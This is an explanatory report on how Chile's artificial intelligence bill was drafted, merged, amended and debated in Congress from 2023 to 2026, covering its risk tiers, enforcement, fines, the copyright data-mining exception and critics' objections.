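# Chile's artificial intelligence bill in Congress: how it was made, amended and contested

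## The two bills and how they became one

Chile has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), but its National Congress has been working on one since April 2023. By early November 2026, the Senate's Committee on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation had unanimously approved the bill in general, which means it accepted the idea of legislating before settling the articles. The full Senate votes next on the text, which the government of President José Antonio Kast has said it wants to replace.

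The bill ranks uses of AI by risk. The more damage a system can do, the more obligations its developers and users have, according to the Senate summary in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. This approach comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and how closely Chile should follow it is one of the main disputes over the bill.

*Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) traces Chile's work on AI policy back to 2019, when a Senate committee called experts together to draft a strategy. The science ministry published a National AI Policy in 2021. The policy was not binding, and the deputies who filed the first bill cited this as one of their reasons.

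### How a bill moves through Congress

A bill starts either as a motion, which up to ten deputies or five senators may sign, or as a message from the President. Congress gives it a bulletin number (boletín), whose last two digits stand for the subject; 19 is science and technology. A committee of the first chamber studies the bill and votes on it as a whole ("in general"), and then the full chamber does too. Members and the government file amendments by a deadline. The committee goes through them article by article (the "discussion in particular"), and the full chamber votes again. A substitute amendment (indicación sustitutiva) replaces the whole text, but the bill keeps its place in the procedure.

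The second chamber repeats these steps. If it changes anything, the bill goes back to the first chamber, which can accept or reject the changes. *Senado despacha a Cámara el Presupuesto 2027, el primero del Pdte Kast* (Hansen, 2026) reported in November that the 2027 budget had reached this third stage. If the first chamber rejects the changes, a mixed committee of deputies and senators looks for a compromise, and both chambers vote on the result. The AI bill started in the Chamber of Deputies and is now in the Senate, so any change the senators make will send it back to the deputies.

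Only the President can attach an urgency label to a bill, which sets Congress a deadline. "Simple" urgency gives a chamber 30 days to deal with the bill, "suma" gives 15 and "discusión inmediata" gives six. The deadlines are weak. In October 2025, Senado de Chile's *Nómina de proyectos en estado de tabla* (2025), a list of bills ready for debate, included a desalination bill under "suma" urgency. The bill was still in its first chamber, and all five senators who had filed it had left the Senate. A government can also restart the clock by withdrawing a label and attaching it again. President Gabriel Boric's government did this with the AI bill's "simple" label on 10 July 2024, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a briefing from the Catholic University's medical school. The Chamber took until October 2025 to pass the bill.

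A second presidential power did more to shape the text. Under article 65 of the Constitution, only the President may propose a law that creates a public service, gives such a body its powers, or concerns taxes or public spending. Lawyers call this the President's exclusive initiative. If deputies include any of these provisions in a motion, the presiding officer of their chamber can declare the motion inadmissible.

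### The deputies' motion of April 2023

Eight deputies filed the first bill on 24 April 2023, as bulletin 15.869-19. They came from across the centre and left, with some from outside both:

- Tomás Lagomarsino and Erika Olivera, independents
- Karen Medina and Rubén Darío Oyarzo, of the Party of the People (Partido de la Gente)
- Eric Aedo, a Christian Democrat
- Cosme Mellado, a Radical
- Marisela Santibáñez, a Communist
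- Nelson Venegas, a Socialist

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies' Committee on Future, Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Chamber's Science Committee). By August 2024 Aedo chaired that committee, and Lagomarsino, Olivera and Oyarzo were members.

Lagomarsino and colleagues (2023), in *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, based their argument partly on recent news: a Kuwaiti outlet had shown an AI-generated newsreader, a Colombian judge had used ChatGPT in deciding a case, and the Chilean prosecution service had announced a system for finding crime patterns. They modelled the law itself on the European regulation, which they wrongly said the EU had adopted in 2021. The European Commission had only proposed it that year, and the final act dates from 2024. Their definition of AI followed the 2021 proposal in listing techniques, which included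 machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods, as well as Bayesian estimation and optimisation.

The deputies classed four kinds of AI system as an unacceptable risk, including social scoring by public authorities, and listed eleven high-risk uses, from electricity supply to border control. Article 6 went well beyond Europe's approach by requiring every developer, provider and user of an AI system, whatever its risk, to get a permit before starting. Applicants would submit the technical documentation to a new National AI Commission, which would have 60 days to approve, refuse or comment. A permit would last five years, and any substantial change to the system would require a new application. The definition of "user" covered any person or company using an AI system, with no exception for private use, so on a literal reading someone opening a chatbot at home would need a permit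 too.

An unstamped draft of the *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* placed the commission inside the science ministry. The minister would chair it and appoint six unpaid members, on the recommendation of the two chambers' science committees and the council of university rectors. The filed text omits the link to the ministry and the membership rules, and in recital 14 the deputies explained that they had left these out to keep the bill admissible. They did not name the constitutional rule, but it was most likely the President's exclusive initiative, since a commission run by a minister is a new public body with public powers.

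So the deputies dealt with the objection themselves before filing, and the Chamber took the motion up two days later. The price was an odd article 5. It describes a commission with the power to license every AI system in Chile, and leaves out who sits on it, who appoints them and who pays for its work. (The medical school's briefing reprints the draft wording, in which the commission looks more complete than it was.)

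### The government's bill of May 2024

Boric signed the government's own bill on 7 May 2024, and his science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, presented it. Eleven ministries sponsored the bill, which became bulletin 16.821-19. Amunátegui and colleagues count 32 permanent articles, but the text filed in the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024) ends at article 31.

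The government dropped the list of techniques. It borrowed a definition from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, under which AI is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It then sorted uses of AI into four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk. Article 6 bans seven kinds of system. One is software that builds face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet or from closed-circuit cameras.
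- High risk. These systems pose a significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights. They are legal if they meet the rules of article 8, on matters such as risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. The text names no product, only the general case of a safety component; automatic braking in a car would fit.
- Limited risk. Here the danger is a minor one of manipulation, deception or error when people deal with a machine, as with a customer-service chatbot. Providers must try to make sure that people know what they are talking to.
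- No evident risk. This is everything else, a spam filter for instance. Eight general principles apply to all operators, this tier included, but breaching them carries no fine.

The government's bill was laxer than the deputies' even on one of the banned systems, live face recognition in public places. Both bills prohibited it but made an exception for fighting crime. The deputies' bill required a court order and limited the exception to Chile's two police forces. The government's bill extended it to all public security and prosecuting bodies acting "in accordance with the law" and did not mention a judge.

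Companies would not need any permits. Each company would use the law and the official list to decide which tier its product belongs to, keep documentation to prove that it complies, and take the product off the market itself if it does not. The authorities would get involved afterwards. This arrangement is usually called self-classification. No article of the bill uses the term, but the arrangement follows from the provisions taken together.

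Article 30 left the contents of the official list to a regulation from the science ministry, due within twelve months of the law's publication. A Technical Advisory Council on AI, with only advisory powers, would propose the contents and revise them at least every two years. The science minister or a delegate would chair the council, which would have fifteen unpaid members: eight from ministries and state agencies, three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society.

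The government assigned enforcement to the data protection agency, which Congress was still creating through a separate bill that became Law 21.719 later in 2024. The government's reason was that every AI system runs on data. The choice also meant it did not have to create another regulator, although the President, unlike the deputies, could have proposed one.

Two further parts aimed to help developers. State bodies could set up sandboxes, where a firm could test a system under an agreed plan before selling it. A firm that followed the plan in good faith would pay no administrative fines, but it would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. Small companies would get priority access to the sandboxes, as far as the budget allowed. Article 31 would add a text-and-data-mining exception to copyright law, letting anyone copy published works for statistical analysis without permission or payment.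 The motion's stated aims had included protecting artistic works.

### The merger

The Chamber joined the two bills within three months. The Facultad de Medicina UC briefing lists them as merged by 1 August 2024, when the text was still before the Chamber's Science Committee. Congress often merges bills on the same subject. An October 2025 list from Senado de Chile, for example, includes an assisted-dying bill made from four others. Both AI bills were before the same committee, and the government had credited the committee's 2023 work on the motion in its message. Joining them also solved the deputies' constitutional problem, because a President's bill can give powers to a public agency and commit money.

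The merged bill kept the motion's title, with its mention of robotics and "related technologies", and took its structure from the government's 2024 bill. The four tiers and the top fine in the version now before the Senate come from that bill, though the Chamber cut much of the rest. The shared title still causes confusion. The entry in the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026), last updated in May 2026, describes a bill that creates a National AI Commission, which only the motion proposed.

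| | Motion, April 2023 | Government bill, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Development, sale, distribution and use of AI, defined by technique | Uses of AI, defined by what the system does |
| Regulator | National AI Commission, with no ministry or members specified | Data protection agency, plus an advisory council |
| Prior control | Permit for every system, valid for five years | None |
| Fines | 200 UTM, doubled for hiding a serious incident or giving false information | Up to 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 UTM, depending on the breach |
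| Prison | For unacceptable-risk systems | None |

The UTM (unidad tributaria mensual) is an inflation-adjusted unit in which Chilean law states fines. At the rates in BioBioChile's *Presupuesto 2027 es aprobado en el Senado* (2026), 200 UTM is about 14.5 million pesos, or US$14,100, and 20,000 UTM is about US$1.4 million. The government raised the highest ordinary fine a hundredfold and told the agency to consider the offender's size and sales. The deputies' flat fine would have meant little to a large company. Their more serious penalties were loss of the permit and, for a banned system, a prison term, which the Penal Code sets at five years and a day to ten years.

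### One hiring program under both texts

Suppose a software firm in Santiago writes a program that ranks job applicants and sells it to a supermarket chain.

The motion classed the program as high-risk because "selection and hiring" was on the deputies' list. The firm needed a permit before developing the program, and the chain needed one before using it. Before approving the program, the commission would ask for, among other things, a plan for finding bias in the data, automatic logs and a button to shut the program down. If the commission had comments, the 60-day wait could grow to four months, with 30 more days for the reply and another 30 for the decision. If someone later reported a malfunction, the commission had to suspend the program for every customer while it reviewed the case, which could take up to 15 days.

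Under the government's bill the firm could start selling at once, though it would first have to work out which tier its program was in, with little guidance from the text. A program that ranks women below equally qualified men seems to meet the general test in article 7, a significant risk to fundamental rights. But the high-risk duties depended on the ministry's list, and the bill did not mention hiring. If the program judged candidates' emotions from video interviews, it might be illegal, because article 6 bans emotion recognition "in workplaces", though it is unclear whether an interview counts as a workplace.

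If hiring were on the high-risk list, the firm would have to test and document the program, and the chain would have to monitor it in use. A rejected candidate could complain to the agency, which could demand the records and fine an offender up to 10,000 UTM. Discrimination also counted as a serious incident under this text, because the definition included violations of fundamental rights. The deputies' definition had covered only death, damage to health, property or the environment, and the disruption of critical infrastructure. If hiring were left off the list, the agency could not fine anyone for breaking the high-risk rules, and the candidate's main remedy would be a civil suit for damages.

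## What the Chamber of Deputies changed

The text the Chamber sent to the Senate on 7 October 2025 had 18 permanent articles, down from 31 in the government's bill. The deputies removed the advisory council and the copyright exception, narrowed the test for high-risk uses and added a duty to label AI-generated content.

### The hearings

The Chamber's Science Committee began hearing experts in 2023, when it had only the deputies' motion to discuss. In *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), slides published by the Chilean business association ICARE, science minister Aisén Etcheverry put the number at about 100 over eight months. Amunátegui and colleagues at the Catholic University count more than 35 participants across 2023 and 2024.

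The figure for the longer period is smaller, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. The minister probably counted people and the university organisations, since a trade association can bring several speakers to one session. Either way, technology companies were able to present their views. The critics whom Amunátegui and colleagues cite from 2024 include Amazon, the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI, an industry group), the Transparency Council (the state body that oversees access to public information) and Carlos Amunátegui himself. The fullest account of the hearings therefore comes partly from someone who was arguing against the text at the time.

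The science ministry held its own talks alongside the committee. The Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS) slides *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, from June 2025, appear to be the ministry's and list three groups: one for congressional advisers, one for academics and other experts, and one for industry.

### The Supreme Court's report

Chile's Constitution requires Congress to consult the Supreme Court on any bill that affects the powers of the courts. On 8 May 2024, a day after the government filed its bill, the Chamber asked the court about article 27, which covers appeals against the data protection agency. The judges replied on 21 June, and the Chamber entered their report in its record on 1 July, according to Facultad de Medicina UC.

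If the agency fines the supermarket chain for how it uses its hiring program, article 27 gives the chain 15 working days to challenge the fine in the Court of Appeals for its place of domicile. The court can suspend the fine if paying it would cause irreparable damage, and it gives the agency ten working days to explain the fine. The losing side then has ten working days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

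The judges broadly approved. Their comments in the Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024) are mostly about Chilean administrative law, which has around 100 procedures for challenging official decisions, each with its own rules. The Court would prefer specialised administrative tribunals. Until Congress creates them, it wants every new law to follow one model, and it checked article 27 for departures from that model.

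The judges proposed letting the chain choose between the court where the agency made its decision and the court where the decision had its effects. They wanted claimants to have a chance to correct a defective filing before a court threw it out. They also asked Congress to specify what kind of appeal could be made to the Supreme Court. They preferred cassation, in which the higher court reviews errors of law and procedure without rehearing the whole case.

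The judges also commented on two articles that the Chamber had not asked about. Article 28 let anyone harmed by an AI system sue the operator for compensation, for an order to stop the harm, and for publication of the judgment in a newspaper at the operator's expense. The Court agreed with Article 29, which sent these suits through Chile's summary procedure, a faster process than an ordinary trial. It was puzzled by a clause that required the newspaper notice only when the judgment expressly ordered it, since every court order has to appear in a judgment anyway.

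Article 28 mattered to people like the rejected job candidate, who might have no other remedy. The Chamber may have removed it. In December 2025, after the bill had reached the Senate, Amunátegui and colleagues complained that its risk system gives an injured person no way to obtain compensation. That would be an odd criticism of the 2024 text, which included Article 28.

### From the Science Committee to the floor

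The Science Committee approved the bill in May 2025, a year after the government filed its version. The bill then went to the Finance Committee, which examines anything that costs public money. The government planned to fund the law's first year from the science ministry's budget, with the Treasury covering any shortfall. Critics had already objected that the data protection agency would get large new powers without a clear increase in funds.

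The government amended its own bill five times while it was in the Chamber. By the last stretch Aldo Valle had replaced Etcheverry as science minister. According to CADE Project's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, the government's August 2025 amendments tied the bill to the National Data Centres Plan, recognised a role for the state in AI infrastructure and called for programmes to teach people about AI. (CADE is a civil-society project on digital policy.)

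Part of this ended up in article 1, which says the state "will promote" the use and development of AI and the infrastructure it needs. Amunátegui and colleagues point out that no other article explains how the state will do this. A court or ministry therefore has very little to apply.

The advisory council was removed from the bill at about the same time. The June slides still include it, as the "Ministerial Advisory Council", so it was removed after the Science Committee's vote, either in the Finance Committee, through the government's own amendments or on the floor. Without the council, the ministry presumably draws up the high-risk list alone, and companies, academics and civil society lose their guaranteed place in the discussion.

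### The text that reached the Senate

| | Government bill, May 2024 | Text sent to the Senate, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 31 permanent articles in ten titles | 18 permanent articles in six titles |
| High-risk test | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights | Significant risk to fundamental rights |
| Incidents | Harm that happened or could have happened | Harm that happened, including copyright infringement |
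| Advisory council | Fifteen members | None |
| Enforcement | Data protection agency | Probably the same agency |
| AI-made content | No labelling duty | Label it, or disclose the alteration |
| Copyright | Text-and-data-mining exception | No exception |
| Maximum fine | 20,000 UTM | 20,000 UTM, as reported |

**High-risk uses.** The Chamber kept the four risk tiers but narrowed the definition of the second, high-risk uses. The change has a limited effect on health, safety and the environment, because the Chilean Constitution protects life, physical integrity, health and a clean environment as rights. It may affect consumers' rights more, because they rest mostly on ordinary law. The hiring program would still count as high-risk if it discriminated against women, but a shopping assistant that steered customers towards more expensive products might not.

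The bill still required no permits, as the science ministry maintained in 2025.

The 2024 bill mostly sorted AI systems into tiers, while the Chamber's text sorts uses of those systems. It defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, as well as selling it and "any activity" by an operator. This breadth undercuts supporters' claim that the text regulates what people do with the technology and leaves the technology itself alone. Under this definition, a software firm that has built a hiring program but not yet sold it is already using AI. The 2024 bill had exempted most research and testing before a product's launch, so a developer would want to know how that exemption fits with the new definition.

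**Incidents.** The 2024 bill's definition of a "serious incident" included malfunctions that could have caused harm, such as a hospital system recommending a fatal dose that a nurse then caught. The Chamber dropped the word "serious" and excluded near misses, so an incident is now a use of AI that actually produces one of the listed consequences. Companies will have less to report, but regulators will lose the near-miss warnings that their counterparts in fields like aviation value most. The Chamber also added serious disruption of public utilities and, more surprisingly, copyright infringement to the list.

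The Chamber probably left enforcement with the data protection agency, as the government had proposed. The June 2025 slides still showed the agency supervising companies and setting standards, in coordination with the National Cybersecurity Agency. Amunátegui and colleagues note that the council was removed, and discuss the data agency's powers without mentioning any change to its role. CADE Project reports that a "dedicated enforcement authority" did not advance in the Chamber, but it probably means a separate AI regulator of the kind proposed in the 2023 motion, which the government had never included in its plans. The Chamber also widened the mandate of the Transparency Council, one of the bodies that had criticised the bill in 2024.

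**Sandboxes.** The sandboxes survived, and even Amunátegui and colleagues count them among the bill's good points. The 2024 bill let any state body set one up within its own field. By June 2025 the ministry said they needed authorisation from a body with regulatory or supervisory powers, which makes sense because firms in a sandbox are exempt from fines. Small companies may have lost some benefits. The 2024 bill promised them priority access, training and a channel for their views on the advisory council. The June slides list only the last two, and the council has since been dropped.

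The Chamber's version would require anyone whose system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text to label the result or disclose that AI has altered it. The government's original bill required only that people be told when they were interacting with a machine, so it might not have covered a fake video of a politician, which people watch without interacting with it.

**Fines.** The reported maximum is still 20,000 UTM, the amount the government set in 2024 for putting a banned system into service. At the rates of 28 October 2026, shown with BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026), that is about 1,443 million pesos, or US$1.46 million. A fine of that size could put a start-up out of business but would be modest for a multinational, because the maximum does not rise with the offender's sales. The EU AI Act sets its top fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide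 turnover, whichever is higher.

### The copyright exception

The largest reversal concerned a single article, the text-and-data-mining exception in the government's bill. It would have become article 71 T of Chile's copyright law, and it covered adapting works, distributing them and communicating them to the public as well as copying them. Three conditions applied:

- Someone had lawfully published the work.
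- The copying served exclusively to extract, compare or classify data, or to analyse it statistically in some other way.
- The use was not a "covert exploitation" of the work.

A company might copy 10,000 Chilean songs to train a music generator. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until they capture patterns in the songs. The government clearly regarded this as statistical analysis, because its message to Congress described such data mining as part of training AI systems. So the company could copy the songs for free. If the generator then produced tracks that competed with the originals, the musicians would have to persuade a court that the company's use of their songs was a "covert exploitation", a term the bill did not define.

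Artists objected that companies would build products out of their work without asking or paying. They had good grounds. The wording required that a work be lawfully published but not that the company obtain its copy lawfully, so read literally it could cover a pirated file of a published album. It also allowed distribution and communication to the public, which seems like more than a developer needs to analyse a work, and it gave artists no way to opt out. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, by contrast, allows commercial data mining only of works the miner has lawful access to, and lets owners reserve their rights.

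The government defended the article as a modernisation of the law. Copyright rules written for books and records make it illegal to copy a work even when nobody will read or hear the copy, and a small Chilean developer cannot negotiate with the owners of a million texts. Another, practical argument for an exception is that copyright is territorial, so a ban in Chile does little to stop a foreign company from training on Chilean songs in a country with looser rules. Japan already allows training on protected material, and Amunátegui and colleagues consider its approach to AI particularly favourable to development.

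For that reason, a ban would achieve less than artists hope, but this doesn't justify leaving them unpaid. The government could have addressed much of the objection with an opt-out or a payment scheme.

The deputies also considered a duty to disclose training data, which was not in the government's original bill. This would help artists, since a songwriter cannot sue or ask for a licence fee without knowing that a company has copied the song. Developers would have to catalogue enormous collections of material and perhaps let competitors see them. Amunátegui and colleagues, who want to scrap the bill's risk tiers, still propose legal audits of training data, though their main worry is personal information.

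The Chamber removed both the data-mining exception and the disclosure duty. Europe has a version of each, and the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Chile was left with its existing copyright law, which has no data-mining exception, and the new line that classes infringement as an "incident", along with deaths and damage to infrastructure. A court would still have to decide under the existing law whether training on a song infringes copyright, and the songwriter would still have to find out about the copying.

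### The exception returns in 2026

The dispute resumed after José Antonio Kast, a conservative, succeeded the left-wing Boric as president in March 2026. Kast put a text-and-data-mining exception into his main economic reform, the National Reconstruction and Economic and Social Development bill. The AI bill, a separate measure, was by then in the Senate.

On 20 May 2026 the deputies rejected the exception by 104 votes to 43, with 7 abstentions. Just over two-thirds of the Chamber's 155 members voted against it. The Chamber's membership had changed since it dropped article 71 T, because Chile held elections in November 2025.

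The Chamber rejected only the exception and sent the rest of the reform to the Senate, although according to one account it rejected the whole reform. Semanario Local (2026) reported that the Chamber approved the reform in general and in particular on the same day. Finance minister Jorge Quiroz called the support historic.

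## The objections: burden, vagueness and copying Europe

Outside copyright, critics have mainly complained that the bill burdens companies, is vague, and copies a European law that does not suit Chile. Most of them were writing about the 2023 motion or the government's bill of May 2024, so some of what they criticized is no longer in the bill. Civil-society critics have instead complained that the protections are too weak.

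### The burden on companies

The bluntest objection came on 27 September 2023, when the Chamber's Science Committee had only the motion to discuss. In *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, Gonzalo Acuña (2023), a neural network researcher at the University of Santiago, told the deputies that their permit system could not work. He argued that companies constantly retrain models, change data and fix faults, so the commission might have to approve new versions every month or even every week. He also said the commission would never learn enough to judge the very large systems arriving from abroad. He feared that permits would take three to six months, while foreign competitors took the market and Chilean start-ups left the country.

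He overstated two of these points. The motion would have required a new permit only after a "substantial" change, and foreign firms would have needed the same permit to sell in Chile. But he was right that a five-year permit makes little sense for a product that may be obsolete long before the permit expires.

Acuña opposed any supervisory commission. He asked the deputies to define the offences, punish developers after a real and reported harm, teach people about AI from primary school to university, and write a law that promotes AI for local problems. The government's 2024 bill partly matched his position by replacing permits with self-classification, but it still gives firms with high-risk products duties before any harm occurs.

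One of his smaller complaints was that the motion's definition of a developer could cover a student's final-year project. The Chamber's 2025 text raises the same question because it counts development and testing as "use". Building such a project would not breach the outright bans, because article 6 forbids only distributing a prohibited system, putting it on the market or putting it into service. It is less clear whether the high-risk duties apply to a university laboratory.

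According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the industry association ALAI objected that the 2024 bill would create too much administrative work for companies and legal uncertainty over the risk tiers and civil liability. The firm with the hiring program would face both problems. It risks a fine if it decides that the program is not high-risk and the agency disagrees, but if it treats the program as high-risk to be safe, it may pay for testing and documentation that the law does not require.

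The science ministry replies that nobody needs prior authorisation, and that the state checks compliance afterwards and only for high-risk uses. This is true, but firms have to do the compliance work before the check. Amunátegui and colleagues still object that this puts the burden of uncertainty on the innovator, who must deal with the paperwork before selling anything.

These costs weigh most on new firms. Natalia González (2025), in *La carrera por regular la inteligencia artificial*, points out that today's technology giants started out with no such rules and can now afford to comply with any. González, then a researcher at the Universidad del Desarrollo, compares compliance costs to a tax that leaves less money for research. She also cites studies that found regulation's effect on innovation depends on the kind of rule, the industry, and the firm's size and age. Her evidence therefore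 supports cheap, flexible rules more than it supports no rules, and she herself rejects laissez-faire.

The bill's main relief for small firms is the sandbox, which the CCS slides describe as a way for start-ups to improve a product without sanctions while they learn. For firms that are not admitted to it, the relief left in the bill is mostly training, and a start-up with a high-risk product seems to have the same duties as a bank.

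In 2024, R. Durán of Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) complained that the data protection agency had no budget to match its new powers, and the Chamber did little to address this. Experts whom the Library of Congress consulted that year doubted that the agency would have enough trained staff. They also predicted that firms unable to afford the required measures would simply not declare that they use AI. If that is right, the burden of self-classification would fall mostly on honest firms.

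### Vague categories

Amazon and Durán both argued in 2024 that the categories of "unacceptable" and "high" risk were too broad. This objection is weaker for the banned uses, because article 6 of the 2025 text refers to article 7 for the uses themselves. Companies can therefore check what is banned, even though the text's description of those uses as "incompatible" with fundamental rights sounds open-ended.

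The high-risk test is much less definite. The Chamber reduced it to a significant risk to fundamental rights, but this didn't make it clearer. Many decisions about a person affect some right. A program that marks school exams affects education, and one that sets waiting lists affects health. The limited-risk tier covers risks that are "not significant", so a great deal of money depends on how "significant" is interpreted. Until the ministry publishes its list, each company has to guess whether its systems are high-risk.

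Some of the drafting was careless. In 2024, Carlos Amunátegui found four definitions about biometrics (data such as faces and fingerprints) that the government could have merged. He also found that the bill defined "emotion recognition system" but used the term in no other article. The government's bill banned reading emotions in workplaces, so the ban presumably used different words. If so, a firm that scores candidates' faces in video interviews could argue that its product falls under the definition but not under the ban.

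The Transparency Council thought the principle of transparency and explainability lacked the detail needed to apply it. This vagueness had little effect on companies, because the 2024 bill set no fines for breaching the principles. It matters more to a rejected job candidate, who cannot tell whether the firm must explain how its program works in general, why she received her score, or nothing at all.

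Amunátegui and colleagues propose an answer for public bodies: people should get the reasons for a decision about them in terms they can follow, without having to understand every technical detail. They borrow four requirements from researchers at NIST, the US standards institute:

- The system gives evidence or reasons for its result.
- The person receiving the explanation can understand it.
- The explanation reflects what the system actually did.
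- The system works only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its result.

A court could apply a rule like that, and nothing in it is peculiar to the public sector.

The council also worried about overlap with existing law. Law 21.719 already limits the personal data that a firm may feed into its hiring program, and Law 20.609 already prohibits discrimination. Amunátegui and colleagues conclude that more ethical rules would duplicate both. That goes too far, because a duty to test a program for bias before using it can reveal discrimination that would go unnoticed under a ban alone, since a candidate may never find out that the program marked her down for being a woman.

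### One chatbot, two uses

In the Catholic University paper, Amunátegui and colleagues argue that the risk of AI comes from the setting where it is used, not from the code. Their main example is a chatbot, which raises questions of consumer law when used for customer service and of medical liability when used as a tool in surgery. They therefore argue that a general law on AI makes as little sense as a general law on electricity or mathematics.

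But the bill classifies AI by use, so it already separates the two cases. The customer-service chatbot would normally be limited risk, while the surgical tool would be high risk because its failure could kill a patient. The same software would therefore carry different duties in each use. The objection applies better to the 2023 motion, which would have required permits for all AI systems.

The example does expose a problem for the company that builds the underlying model. The company cannot know whether customers will use the model in a help desk or an operating theatre. But the 2025 text counts development as a use, so the company may have to choose a tier before anyone has decided what the model is for. Durán raised the difficulty of classifying such multipurpose models in 2024. The EU wrote a separate chapter for them, which presumes a "systemic risk" if training took at least 10²⁵ calculations,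 but Chile's bill has no such chapter.

The bill also leaves open which regulator is in charge. Health authorities already supervise hospitals, and financial regulators supervise banks. If the data protection agency supervises their AI as well, a hospital may get conflicting instructions, and classifying uses does not prevent this. Congress could fix it by adding an article specifying which regulator decides. But some uses, such as a program that helps landlords choose tenants, have no specialised regulator, and a general law would at least cover those.

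### Copying Europe

Critics of the European model say Chile is importing the EU's risk tiers without the institutions that support them. The EU had strong data protection and cybersecurity rules before it regulated AI. Chile has a small AI industry and less money to fit foreign rules into its own legal system. Amunátegui and colleagues cite Centro de Innovación UC's *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024) for the view that Chile should first put its new data protection law into practice, and that it needs simpler AI rules, limited to the most important areas and to what the state can realistically supervise. vLex's *Proyecto de Ley sobre Inteligencia Artificial* adds that Europe designed its rules for places with a very different level of wealth.

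The Senate's own expert panel on AI also concluded in a 2023 report that Chile was not ready for a general law. It said Congress should first find out which existing laws no longer fitted the technology. The committee that convened the panel has now approved the bill in general. The gap with Europe has narrowed since 2023, because Congress passed a cybersecurity law and the data protection law in 2024, but building agencies that can enforce them will take longer.

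The case for following Europe rests partly on trade. A Chilean firm that sells its hiring software in Spain has to obey the EU AI Act anyway, and similar rules at home could save it from doing the compliance work twice. The CCS slides list alignment with international standards among the reasons to regulate, and Amunátegui and colleagues count it among the bill's merits. Alignment helps a firm that sells only in Chile much less.

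Others value the European approach for its protection of rights. Peña and Martabit (2024) draw on it for principles that a Chilean law could adopt. Martabit runs an AI company, so not everyone in the industry opposes the European approach. In their student thesis, *Importancia y necesidad de una pronta regulación de la inteligencia artificial*, Romo and Vega (2025) argue that without a law no authority has the power to control discriminatory algorithms, and that each delay leaves Chile further behind the technology. They also warn against copying rules that do not fit. Campusano and Giesen (2024), however, think the EU act does more to promote Europe's internal market than to protect people's rights, which worries them because other countries will follow it.

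The EU gave its critics a new argument in 2026 when it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The change came through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for uses such as hiring had been due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules will now apply from 2 August 2028.

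In December 2025, Amunátegui and colleagues wrote that the EU was considering delays to its AI law, and that a long delay would show weaknesses in the law's design. The European Commission had proposed the postponement in November, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The delay is stronger evidence that Europe was unprepared than that risk tiers are a mistake. The EU kept the tiers, and the amendment containing the postponement also banned apps that make fake nude images.

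The European delay should still worry supporters of the Chilean bill, because the 2024 version gave the science ministry twelve months to write the regulation listing high-risk uses, and the Chamber has since removed the council that would have helped. The delay also weakens the trade argument for passing the bill quickly, since Chilean exporters now have until the end of 2027 to meet the European rules on hiring software. The Kast government shares the objection to the European model, as T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August.

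### The sector-by-sector alternative

Amunátegui and colleagues would delete the risk tiers and the fines that go with them. Carlos Amunátegui had already testified on the bill in 2024, and the paper cites his comments among the criticisms it collects, so it is partly a continuation of his case. Its proposals are more detailed than those of most other critics:

- Congress would amend the laws of each sector where AI has exposed a gap, starting with consumer sales, motor vehicles and medical devices. Existing regulators would enforce the changes. The consumer service has already issued guidance on AI, and the financial regulator has consulted on rules for algorithmic trading.
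- All developers would follow minimum standards, whatever the purpose of their system. They would keep records, test in proportion to the harm they could foresee, and check that their training data was lawful and suitable.
- A firm with a certificate under an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would get a "safe harbour": courts would presume that it had taken due care.
- Public bodies would have to register a system and have it audited before using it to allocate benefits.

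Under this plan the rejected candidate would sue for damages. She would normally have to prove that the firm was at fault, that the program caused her loss, and what the loss was. If the firm had a certificate, the court would presume that it had been careful. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work, and a well-managed company can still sell a program that ranks women too low. The candidate could challenge the presumption, though most of the evidence would be on the firm's computers. The paper suggests that courts could shift the burden of proof if the firm had failed to keep records or destroyed them.

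The harder problem is that many people would never sue. Amunátegui and colleagues acknowledge that digital harm often consists of small losses spread over many people, and that often nobody is entitled to sue or would find it worthwhile. This is a good reason to have an agency that can fine a company without waiting for a lawsuit. They compare the situation to collective actions in consumer law, but the comparison doesn't fit job applicants, who are not the firm's customers.

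Sector rules might not be lighter, either. China, one of the paper's examples of a country without a general AI law, has had binding rules on labelling AI-generated content since September 2025. Japan is a better example for the paper's argument, because its 2025 law sets out principles and responsibilities without risk tiers. Certification also costs money, so the start-ups that critics of the bill want to protect would be the least likely to qualify for the safe harbour.

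### Critics who want stronger protection

In *Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos* (2023), María Paz Canales reviewed the motion for the rights organisation Global Partners Digital. She welcomed its bans, its general transparency rules and its aim of preventing algorithmic discrimination. But she found the high-risk list too short, giving health as an example, and wanted a clearer way of assessing risk. The motion did not require companies to explain a system's limits or where its data came from. She also asked the deputies to reconsider the size of the penalties.

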